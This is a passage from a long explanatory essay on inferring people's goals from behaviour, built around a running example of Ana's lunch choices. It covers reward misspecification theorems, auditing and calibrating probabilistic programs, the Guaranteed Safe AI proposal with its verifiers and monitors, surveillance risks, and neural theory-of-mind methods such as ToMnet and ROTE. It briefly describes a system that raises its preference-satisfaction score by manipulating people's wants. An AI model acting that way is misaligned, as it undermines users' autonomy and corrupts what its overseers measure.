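If R̂ must rank every plan as R does, and not just agree about the best ones, a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann rule that still lets us infer a correct ranking. Scaling the inferred reward up or down can compensate for that error. The utilities in Ana's program are fixed numbers and can't be rescaled, so changing β altered its posterior.

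These definitions treat a tiny error and a disastrous one alike. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 they rank all plans identically, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at about 0.5 they are unrelated. A choice rule f is ε-robust to g if four conditions hold:

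1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance is also at most ε, so the observer would do well if the assumption were right.
3. Every behaviour that g can produce is possible under f.
4. f and g are not the same rule.

A rule like Boltzmann's, which determines the ranking of plans when it is correct, is ε-robust exactly when the person behaves as the rule predicts for someone whose reward is at most ε away from the person's own. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a similar condition. It proves that if a slightly mistaken demonstrator's behaviour fits a nearby reward, then, given enough data, the inferred reward works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator does.

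Many plausible errors don't fit this description. Skalse and Abate proved that, however small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be 0.5 or more. In their 2022 paper, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward.

For example, suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.9. The observer cannot rule out a reward that adds 900 for entering the park and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later, because the two cancel at 0.9. At Ana's own 0.89, they leave a surplus of 900 − 890 = 10, which is more than any lunch is worth to her. However small the observer's error, a large enough bonus and penalty would produce the same surplus.

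A similar theorem covers mistakes about what actions lead to. Suppose Ana has a 0.6 probability of getting a table at the café and otherwise has to queue. A table is worth 2 to her and a queue is worth 0, so the trip has an expected value of 1.2. An observer who thinks the probability is 0.5 could get the same 1.2 by assuming that a table is worth −8 to her and a queue 10.4, and conclude that she goes there for the queue.

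Skalse and Abate also prove that the Boltzmann rule cannot guarantee a good answer if the person's behaviour departs even slightly from it. If the café is worth 0.01 more to Ana than the bar, she chooses the café 50.25% of the time, and if it is worth 0.01 less, she chooses it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse her inferred preference.

This last theorem is less alarming than it looks, because the distance measure ignores how much a person cares. A mistake about someone who is almost indifferent counts as much as a mistake about someone with strong feelings. Skalse and Abate anticipate part of this objection and show that requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help. But their construction reaches that size by adding a potential like the one in the park, which doesn't change how much better one plan is than another, so the person in the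 example still has very little at stake.

The theorems about discounting and outcomes are harder to dismiss, though they also describe the worst case. They depend on strange hypotheses, such as a reward of 900 for entering a park, and a single strange pair removes the guarantee. A short list of sensible goals wouldn't contain such a pair. This may be partly why moderate errors in the assumed planner did little damage in the tests of Sequential Inverse Plan Search. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must then be among those that remain.

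### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, look at the average case as well as the worst. They too can construct a tiny bias that ruins the inference, by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. They consider this unlikely to happen by accident, and prove that under certain conditions

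average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action attractive again. Under this condition, halving the divergence halves the bound, so more accurate models of people give tighter guarantees about what they want.

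Hong and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but it can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 7.3. For comparison, the divergence between always taking one action and choosing among four at random is only 1.4.

Their experiments are more encouraging than this calculation. In simulated mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence, without sudden jumps. The researchers also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these players, and the inferred reward improved as they gradually moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitation. But the only unknown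 in the reward was the position of the landing pad, which excludes most of the strange alternatives that the negative theorems rely on.

Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely true in practice, and that log-concavity is hard to interpret. They also criticise measuring error by the distance between the reward's parameters, since two rewards with similar parameters can lead to opposite plans. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the limitations of the single-reward assumption and the distance measure, and give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. The two sets of results are compatible, because inference can be stable when the structure of the reward is right and only a few numbers are unknown, but have no guarantee when the reward could be almost anything.

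### Learning how people go wrong

One response to misspecification is to take better choice rules from psychology, as the work on hyperbolic discounting did. But psychology gives only rough guidance on the numbers in those rules. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely, and their theorem does not protect against picking the wrong one.

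Another approach is to learn a person's biases from data. Rohin Shah and three colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. They assumed that the person's goal changes from task to task while their way of planning stays the same. The theorem about planners and rewards still applies, since someone who avoids what they value could do so in every task. The method therefore needs either a starting assumption, such as that people plan roughly rationally, or some tasks in which the researcher already knows the reward. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

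Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in 2021 that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a reward than optimal behaviour does, if the observer models the irrationality correctly. For example, with no noise and k = 1, Alice sets out for the café only if it is worth more than 1.75 doughnuts to her, and gives in at the second branch only if it is worth less than 3. Her failed trip therefore shows that she values the café at between 1.75 and 3 doughnuts. A patient person who walked straight to the café would show only that they preferred it, and might value it at 2 doughnuts or 200.

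Random errors can be informative for the same reason. If Ana always took the better option, she would go to the café every day whether it was worth 1 more than the bar or 10 more. Under the Boltzmann rule, she goes there more often when the difference is larger, so an observer can estimate the difference from the share of days she goes.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias, though. If Alice's k were 2, the same trip would imply that the café is worth between about 1.9 and 5 doughnuts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Chan and colleagues also found that the inferred reward had large errors when the assumed bias was wrong, and that these errors shrank as the model improved.

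### Whether preferences are values

Even if the choice rule is right and only one reward function fits the behaviour, that function might not represent what the person values. Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues make this case in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They criticise the view that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that AI systems should therefore aim to satisfy them.

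They argue that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. Ana might choose salad for her health, out of concern for animals or to please a friend, and a utility of 3 for salad doesn't distinguish between these reasons. They would lead to different choices if her doctor's advice changed or the friend moved away, and Ana might be proud of one and embarrassed by another.

They also argue that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Suppose Ana has to choose between lunch with a friend in trouble and finishing work that her colleagues need, and neither seems better to her. If the two were exactly equal, adding a free coffee to the lunch would make her prefer lunch. It doesn't, so she isn't indifferent. A utility function has to rank one option above the other or make them equal, and an inverse planner given data in which she chose each about half the time would record a tie.

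The third view they criticise is expected utility theory, according to which a rational agent maximises the average utility of its possible outcomes. They argue that rational agents need not follow the theory, and that it does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

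The main defence of preferences is that the word can cover much more than a taste for salad. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites Stuart Russell's principles for beneficial machines, which include satisfying human preferences as fully as possible and learning them from behaviour. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) uses "preferences" for everything a person might care about, however far in the future. By that definition, Ana's concern for animals and her wish to be a good friend are both preferences. This answers much of the complaint about missing reasons, although it doesn't supply a common scale. It also makes inference harder, because a lunch is much weaker evidence about someone's hopes for the distant future than about their taste in food.

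Inferred preferences can also be useful without being a complete account of anyone's values. Rawat and Rust describe a model of drivers' preferences that Google fitted to 110 million trips. The model improved the quality of Google's suggested routes by 16% to 24%. In another study, economists inferred what Danish car owners wanted and used the results to predict the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried. Neither application requires the inferred reward to capture why people drive, but people's reasons matter more when an assistant makes decisions on their behalf.

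Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues look for a middle way by starting from a list of named values, learning a separate reward for each, and then learning how much weight each person gives it. In one of their simulations, based on Shanghai's roads, different drivers weigh several values when choosing a route. This shows more of the reasons behind a choice than a single number does. But adding up the weighted rewards assumes a fixed rate of exchange between values, and behaviour is still ambiguous when values go together. If the fastest road is usually also the safest, choosing it shows little about whether speed or safety matters more to the driver.

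Whoever is trying to satisfy people's preferences can also change them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative advertising, after which a system infers from people's purchases that they like the product. The purchases are consistent with people wanting the product, but equally consistent with the advertisement having impaired their judgement without changing what they want. A system that scores itself by satisfied preferences may even score higher by steering people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

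Knowing the true reward would not entirely solve this. If Ana sometimes chooses badly by her own standards, an assistant that cared only about her reward would do better by taking the choice away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics does not account for self-determination. Ana's preferences, in Russell's broad sense, could include a wish to choose for herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could instead make respect for her choices part of the assistant's role, so the assistant would not have to infer that wish from her lunches.

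## What an auditor can check in an explicit model

Whether an assistant tries to satisfy Ana's preferences or to fill a role that respects them, it will act on some estimate of what she wants, and someone else may need to check that estimate. An audit of value inference is a set of questions whose answers a second person can confirm by reading the program or running it again. For the original lunch program, with its two hypotheses, the audit is short:

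| Question | How to check | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which goals and beliefs does the program consider? | Read the random choices | A taste for noodles or for salad; Ana always knows both places are open |
| What priors do they get? | Read the probabilities | 0.5 each |
| How much did the walk count? | Compare the likelihoods | A log likelihood ratio of 3.7 in favour of salad |
| How far does the answer depend on β? | Rerun with β = 0.5 | The posterior for salad falls from 0.976 to 0.839 |
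| What if Ana thought the bar was closed? | Edit her belief and rerun | The posterior for salad falls to 0.57 |

### Working through the lunch program

The code shows which explanations its author included, but the auditor has to think of the missing ones. To see how much they might matter, the auditor can add a catch-all hypothesis, "some other reason", under which Ana is equally likely to go to either place. If it gets a prior of 0.10 and each taste gets 0.45, the posterior for salad drops from 0.976 to 0.85, and "some other reason" gets 0.13. The original result therefore depends on the assumption that only a taste for noodles or salad could have decided where Ana went.

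Priors and observations are easiest to compare as natural logarithms, because these add up:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + the log likelihood ratio of each observation

With equal priors, the first term is 0, and the walk adds log(0.731/0.018) = 3.7. If the café had been next door to the bar, choosing it would have added only 2.1, so the distance accounts for the other 1.6. A prior of 0.1 for salad would subtract 2.2. With equal priors, a trip to the noodle bar the next day would subtract 1.3 from the 3.7 and leave 2.4, a probability of 0.92. An auditor who distrusts one of these entries can remove it and see what remains. This is harder when Ana's beliefs change, because the weight of Tuesday's lunch then depends on what she saw on Monday.

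Whether the choice of β matters depends on what the assistant will do with the answer. Suppose it orders a salad for Ana only if the probability that she prefers salad is above 0.9. Any β above about 0.64 leads to the same order, so the auditor only needs to check whether there is good reason to think β is that high.

The auditor gets the last answer in the table by changing what Ana believes under both hypotheses. A trip to the bar is now worth −3 to her whichever food she prefers. She goes to the café with probability 0.982 if she prefers salad and 0.731 if she prefers noodles, so her walk there is weak evidence of her taste.

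An auditor can ask the same questions of larger programs. For Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the auditor would read the list of goals and their priors, then vary the assumed search budget and heuristic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a similar check when they tested SIPS on agents that did not plan the way it assumes.

### Checking the inference as well as the model

A computer can list every case in Ana's program, so the answer is exact. For larger programs it has to approximate the answer, and the approximation can fail even if every line of the model is right. *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging* (Nussbaumer, Böck and Cito, 2025) gives a textbook example of a short program that estimates how much coaching raised test scores at eight schools. The program looks correct and runs without an error message, but it approximates the posterior poorly. To find out why, a user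 might have to examine 40 plots for each type of diagnostic, one for each of ten unknowns in each of four runs.

The simplest check is to repeat the inference with more particles and see whether the answer changes. For the open-ended version of SIPS, raising the number from 2 to 50 cut the variation between runs by more than three quarters. But runs can also agree because they all leave out the same possibility. If we run Ana's program 20 times and keep the runs that end at the café, there is an 83% chance that she prefers noodles in none of them. The estimated probability that she prefers salad is then 100%, and most repetitions of the 20 runs will give the same result.

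Comparing the approximation with an exact answer on a small case can expose this kind of error. *AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) extends the idea to cases where the best available reference is a more thorough approximation. It estimates the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two algorithms' answers. For Ana, an approximation that gave salad a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.976 would have a divergence of about 0.11, and one that gave the noodle hypothesis zero probability would have an infinite divergence.

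AIDE has to estimate how likely each algorithm was to return a given answer, which the algorithm could have reached by many routes. It therefore treats the algorithm as a probabilistic program and samples random choices that could have led to that answer. In one test, the posterior had two peaks and a faulty algorithm missed one of them. A standard measure, the estimated probability of the data, suggested that the algorithm had nearly converged, while AIDE detected the missing peak. AIDE works with sequential Monte Carlo, the method SIPS uses, but according to the AIDE paper, it is not practical for algorithms that repeatedly revise a single run, such as the one Church uses. AIDE also can't detect a missing peak if the reference algorithm misses it too.

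### Simulation-based calibration

Another check needs no reference answer. It uses the program to create people whose tastes we know, then tests whether the inference recovers those tastes as often as it should. One success or failure proves little, as Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. For instance, a simulated noodle-lover occasionally walks to the café. A correct program will then give 0.976 to the wrong taste, while a broken one that ignores the walk will give 0.5 and look better. Their procedure therefore uses many simulated people:

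1. Draw a taste from the prior.
2. Simulate a lunch for someone with that taste.
3. Run the inference on that lunch and draw 99 tastes from the posterior.
4. Code noodles as 0 and salad as 1, and count how many of the 99 draws are lower than the true taste.
5. Repeat many times and plot how often each count occurs.

If the code and the inference are both correct, every count from 0 to 99 should be equally common. For a quantity with many possible values, such as what a salad is worth to Ana, the shape of a plot of the counts helps diagnose the fault. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide, a U shape means they are too narrow, and a slope means they are biased in one direction.

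Ana's taste has only two values, so many draws tie with the true one. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method by breaking these ties at random. It also fixes a more serious weakness in the original test. If a bug makes the program ignore Ana's lunch and return the prior, the program still passes, because its draws and the true tastes both split evenly between noodles and salad.

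An auditor can fix this by ranking tastes by how probable they make the simulated lunch. The true taste produced that lunch, so it usually scores higher than a taste drawn at random. In Ana's case, the true taste would beat a single draw from the broken program 68% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, compared with 50% for a correct program.

Checking calibration over the whole prior can still miss errors. The inference might be biased one way for some people and the opposite way for others, or fail only in a rare case like Ana's. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the observed data. For Ana, the auditor would draw a taste from the posterior after her real walk, simulate another lunch with that taste, and run the inference on both lunches together. In one of the paper's case studies, this check found a fault that the ordinary check missed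 even after many simulations. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) also tries to correct miscalibrated answers.

### Predicting what Ana does next

All these simulated people choose lunch as the program assumes, so a program with a false model of Ana can pass every calibration test. An auditor can test the model with a posterior predictive check, which draws tastes from the posterior, simulates new behaviour from them and compares it with what Ana does.

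Suppose that over the next four working weeks, Ana goes to the café on 16 days out of 20 and to the noodle bar on the four Fridays. The program expects about 15 café visits from a salad-lover, so an auditor who counted only the visits would find nothing wrong. But if the program were right, four noodle bar visits would all fall on Fridays only once in 4,845 times. Perhaps Ana has been meeting a friend who doesn't work on Fridays.

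Passing a predictive check is therefore not enough to validate a model, as *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) also notes. A failed check doesn't show whether the model or the inference is at fault, so it makes sense to test the inference first. No predictive check can detect the case where Ana avoids what she values.

### What reading a program does not reveal

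Renaming the program's first variable from `prefers` to `habit` or `x7` would not change any of the results. Goodman and colleagues explain that a symbol in Church has no property except being equal to itself and different from every other symbol. The word "salad" therefore gets its meaning only from the rest of the program, through utilities and choices. An auditor who assumes that a variable called `goal` corresponds to something in Ana's mind is relying on the programmer's choice of name.

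Programs also get harder to read as they grow. An auditor can check eight numbers one by one, but might not notice how a belief update on one page changes the effect of a cost term on another page. Automatic checks such as memo's catch only some kinds of mistakes.

Seeing how a model works may make people worse at noticing its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula, which used either two features of the apartment or eight. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at anticipating its predictions. But in the first experiment, people who saw either formula were less likely than those who didn't to correct its serious overestimates for two unusual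 apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

Too much information seems to have been the problem. When the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected its mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate first. An auditor might likewise correct a program's mistakes better by interpreting Ana's walk before looking at the program's answer. But the participants were laypeople using a linear formula, so specialists reading a probabilistic program might behave differently.

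The closest evidence on probabilistic programs comes from Nussbaumer and colleagues, who gave 18 experienced participants a tool that displays warnings and plots while inference is running. The tool significantly reduced the time and difficulty of finding and fixing inference problems, but the study did not compare explicit programs with neural networks. There appear to be no studies of whether people find errors more reliably in a goal-inference program than in a neural network that does the same job. The case for easier auditing therefore rests on worked examples like Ana's lunch and on general reasoning.

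When a language model supplies the likelihoods, as in AutoToM, they are opaque, but an auditor can still test them, for example by changing the person's name and seeing whether the probability changes. If a language model wrote the whole program, the auditor also has to check that the code matches the situation it is meant to describe.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to use explicit models for much more than auditing. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. In their approach, a world model describes the effects of the AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to check that the outputs meet the specification. The paper ranks world models by how much assurance they offer, and one level requires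 an audit by human experts. Language models could help write such models as probabilistic programs.

Suppose a kitchen robot may order lunch only if there is less than a 5% chance that Ana would have preferred the other dish. With β = 1, the lunch program puts that chance at 2.4% for a salad, so a verifier would approve the order. With β = 0.5, the chance is 16%, and the verifier would refuse. Both verdicts follow from the program, so the reliability of the guarantee depends on how accurate the value of β is.

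Andrew Dickson objects to the whole approach because its guarantees concern a simplified model, which may differ from the world. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be imprecise and still be reliable. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A monitor would also compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a more cautious system if they diverged.

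We can try this with Ana by replacing single numbers with ranges. If β is between 0.5 and 2, and the prior for salad is between 0.1 and 0.5, then the posterior for salad is between 0.37 and just under 1. This is safer than saying 0.976, but the range is too wide for us to choose her lunch from it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, doubts that models can be both sound and informative enough to be useful. He supports monitoring, but argues that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. He also complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of current AI to argue that it is important.

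Ammann accepts that the approach is less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out across a large group. This is the most important limitation for models of human goals. She doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots either, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Electrical grids and supply chains suit it better. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself expresses doubt that a model of human beings could be both readable and accurate. One reader suggested avoiding a model of human psychology by limiting how many bits of information an AI system may send to a person. That might limit manipulation, but it would not help an assistant work out what the person wants.

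*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety guaranteed by design among its research areas, but says that suitable world models "remain challenging to construct". The best-known attempt is Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand its general modelling and verification tools. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), adds that the change moved £18 million to these tools. She also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only with such verifiers in place. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity.

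Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the work of proving things, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit. Dickson had already argued that the hardest steps are modelling the world and deciding what to require, both of which come before the proof. In Ana's case, a faster verifier would not help anyone choose β or notice that the program leaves out her friend.

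### Who else can read the inferences

A readable record of why an assistant thinks Ana likes salad also contains information about Ana, which her employer could use to find out where she goes and whom she meets. Someone could also change the list of goals so that the program infers criminal plans instead of lunch preferences. One of the test domains for SIPS already involves inferring what an attacker on a computer network is trying to do.

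Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this concern in the paper that introduced SIPS. They think it highly likely that governments, militaries and the security industry will adopt mature versions of such technology for surveillance or manipulation. They write that inferring "suspicious intent", which may sound harmless, would happen in societies that already over-police marginalised people. They also warn that even a helpful assistant could reduce people's autonomy, and say it should have the consent of the people it helps.

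An auditor could judge from the priors how much harm a surveillance system could do. Suppose a security camera records someone walking in a way that is 40 times as likely for a thief as for anyone else, which is about as strong as the evidence from Ana's walk. If one passer-by in 10,000 is a thief, the probability that this person is a thief is only 0.4%. An operator who sets the prior to 50% would get 97.6%. If the prior comes from arrest records, the system will rate people in heavily policed neighbourhoods as more suspicious for the same behaviour. An auditor could find such a prior in the code, but only if the operator let them see it.

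## How neural networks compare at predicting minds and behaviour

If a neural network did the security camera's job, its prior would be somewhere in millions of weights, and even an auditor with full access couldn't read it. A network might still be worth using if it predicted people more accurately, answered faster, or saved someone the work of writing a model by hand.

### Copying what people do

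The simplest approach is behaviour cloning. Researchers record what someone did in each situation and train a network to give those actions a high probability, without asking why the person took them. A network trained on Ana's twenty lunches would learn that she goes to the noodle bar every Friday and the café on all other days. Nobody would have to specify utilities, β or a planner, and each prediction would take one quick pass through the network.

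The network's predictions are harder to trust when circumstances change. Suppose the café moves next door to the noodle bar. In the program for Ana's lunch, we would set the penalty for the walk to zero, and the probability that a salad-lover chooses the café would rise from 0.731 to 0.953. The network has no examples of a nearby café, so nothing in its training settles what it will predict. The program's answer could also be wrong, for instance if Ana goes to the café for the company, but we can see which assumption it depends on.

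### A network that learns about agents in general

Cloning one person also ignores what other people's behaviour could teach us about her. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet on many agents, so that it could predict a new one after seeing very little of it. ToMnet has three parts:

1. The character net reads the agent's past episodes and condenses them into a short list of numbers.
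2. The mental state net does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
3. The prediction net combines both lists with the current state, and predicts the agent's next action and which object it will end up with.

Researchers train all three parts together. After training, the weights act as a prior over agents in general, and the character net's numbers act as a posterior for the particular agent being observed.

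The first test used agents that moved at random in an 11-by-11 grid. Each agent had its own fixed tendency to go in certain directions. The exact Bayesian answer is easy to calculate for such simple agents, and ToMnet came close to it. It did worse on agents from a different population, because its prior came from the agents in its training data.

In a later test, each agent preferred one of four objects, and a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for every step. After seeing an agent take a long detour to one object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek out the same object again. After seeing an agent take the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that the agent would again take whichever object was nearest. An onlooker draws the same kind of conclusion from Ana's long walk to the café, but ToMnet learned to draw it from examples instead of calculating it from the penalties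 for movement.

ToMnet also learned to allow for false beliefs. In some episodes the objects swapped places out of the agent's sight, and the agent carried on as if nothing had moved. Rabinowitz and colleagues used this to build a grid version of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to say where Sally will look for something that was moved while she was away. ToMnet passed, although in this experiment it was trained only on the agents' behaviour, not on their beliefs.

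We can sometimes read what such a network has learned. When the character net could use only two numbers to describe each agent, a plot of them showed which object each agent preferred. More complicated agents needed eight numbers, and the researchers could make little sense of these until they added a penalty for storing information. The numbers then separated the agents by type and by preference. They also split one type into agents that followed walls on the left and agents that followed walls on the right, a difference the researchers hadn't known about. A hand-written hypothesis space would have left this difference out, though a person still had to work out what the two clusters meant.

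*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) notes that ToMnet generalises well to new kinds of agents, but lists the large amount of training data it needs as one of its limitations. Extra agents are easy to generate in a grid world, but collecting lunch records from thousands of people would be expensive and intrusive.

### Scripts without goals or beliefs

A third approach keeps the explicit hypotheses and Bayes' rule but drops the goals. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, start from the observation that much of everyday life follows routines. A driver can predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light and then cross, without knowing where the pedestrian is going. Their system, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), looks for routines of this kind:

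1. A language model reads what the agent has done so far and writes up to 30 short Python programs that might produce the same behaviour. The prompt asks for simple, deterministic rules.
2. Each program's prior is the probability with which the language model generated its text, which tends to favour short programs.
3. At each step, the action that a program predicts gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the program's likelihood.
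4. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood. If a program matches none of twenty observed actions, the language model writes a replacement.
5. The programs vote on the next action, with their posteriors as weights.

Two scripts for Ana might be "always go to the café" and "go to the noodle bar on Fridays and to the café on other days". They differ only on the four Fridays. If ε is 0.1, the second script gives Ana's actual choice on each Friday a probability of 0.9, and the first gives it 0.1. The evidence therefore favours the second script by 9⁴, or 6,561, to one. Even if the language model gave the shorter script a prior 50 times as high, the Friday script would end up with a probability of 0.99.

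Neither script contains a taste for salad, a penalty for walking or a belief about what is open. A script can also be run directly, without a planner, which saves most of the computation in inverse planning. A utility of 3 for salad doesn't predict what Ana will do until a planner has worked out how she would get one.

### How well the scripts predict

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world, where agents walk around and carry coloured blocks, and in Partnr, a simulated household in which a robot does chores. The grid-world agents followed ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling the walls or collecting green blocks. Language models controlled the agents in Partnr. The table gives each method's share of correct predictions with whichever of three language models gave the best result. The methods had to predict about ten steps ahead in the grid world, but only the next type of action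 in the household.

| Method | Scripted agents in the grid | People in the grid | Household agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Asking the language model directly | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| AutoToM | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Guessing at random | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Behaviour cloning was also significantly less accurate than ROTE in all three settings. For the grid world, the researchers trained a network similar to ToMnet on 900 recordings of the same ten scripts. ROTE needed no such training, although its language model had already learned from a lot of code, probably including many grid worlds.

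The comparison with AutoToM, which uses a language model to supply the hypotheses and likelihoods for an inverse planner, is much less informative. AutoToM did no better than guessing in two of the three settings, and with two of the three language models it got nothing right. These models had only 8 to 16 billion parameters, while AutoToM's designers had used the far larger GPT-4o. Its failure was probably due more to the small models than to inverse planning. A hand-written planner, such as the one in Sequential Inverse Plan Search, would have been a more interesting rival, but Jha and colleagues did not test one.

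In the study with people, ten participants acted out the scripts from descriptions. Another 25 watched twenty steps of a recording of one of these players and predicted the next five. ROTE was about as accurate as these observers, who had also seen three other recordings of the same player. It was more accurate on repetitive patterns, such as walking up and down or in an L shape, but people were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol and players who were moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Because the players were told to follow scripts, the study doesn't show how much of people's ordinary behaviour is scripted.

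ROTE's scripts also carried over to new surroundings. After watching an agent for twenty steps in one grid, ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different grid without updating anything. It was less accurate than in the original grid, but more accurate than the other methods.

ROTE's first prediction is slower than behaviour cloning or asking the language model directly, because ROTE has to write and weigh its programs. Each later prediction only requires running those programs, while AutoToM and direct questioning need new text from the language model at every step. Over thirty predictions, this makes ROTE orders of magnitude faster than those two methods, but only as long as the agent keeps to its routine.

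When Jha and colleagues forced every program into a strict set of states and transitions, ROTE did about as well as before on the scripted agents, but its accuracy in the household fell from 0.54 to 0.44. They suggest that inverse planning may suit settings like the household better, because the agents there pursue goals and can't see everything.

### Recovering longer programs

Newer language models can reconstruct much longer scripts. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), a language model watches a hidden program play one of five games, including poker and a snake game, and tries to write code that makes the same moves. The 75 hidden programs range from 29 to 443 lines. The score is the distance between the two programs' actions, so a poker bet of 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small error.

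Starting from a simple program for each game, GPT-5 closed 72% of this distance on average, and the weakest of the twelve entries closed 34%. Complete success was rare, with GPT-5.5 reproducing up to seven of the 75 programs almost perfectly, at $7 to $13 per attempt. The much smaller Gemma 4 31B closed about half of the distance for six cents.

Rahmani and colleagues also tried a version of ROTE's method, in which the language model wrote five programs and Bayesian weighting selected among them. With GPT-5, the remaining distance was 0.23, compared with 0.15 when the model repeatedly revised one program against new evidence. The Bayesian version had only one round of observations and far fewer programs than ROTE normally uses, but the result suggests that revising a program can work better than weighting several unrevised ones.

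The language models could also design opponents to provoke revealing behaviour. These experiments hardly helped GPT-5, whose distance was 0.16 without them, but they reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's distance from 0.26 to 0.20. All of these results concern players that were programs, and a person may have no such program to find.

### Asking the same question in two ways

We can also ask a language model directly what someone thinks or will do. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews the early tests of this ability. In one study, GPT-4 did as well as people on standard false-belief stories, but critics replied that its training data probably contained many of them. Another study used forty new stories to rule out memorisation, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such stories could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one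 story, a person who can't see inside a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" should expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the story explained that people can see into a transparent bag, so the model may have had more trouble working out what the person could see than what the person would believe.

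Another test checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.731 that a salad-lover would walk to the far café and 0.018 that a noodle-lover would. With equal priors, these numbers imply a probability of 0.976 that Ana prefers salad, given that she walked there. If the model answers 0.60 when asked directly about her taste, its answers can't all come from one model of Ana. The program for her lunch can't produce this inconsistency, because the same lines of code generate both the prediction and the inference.

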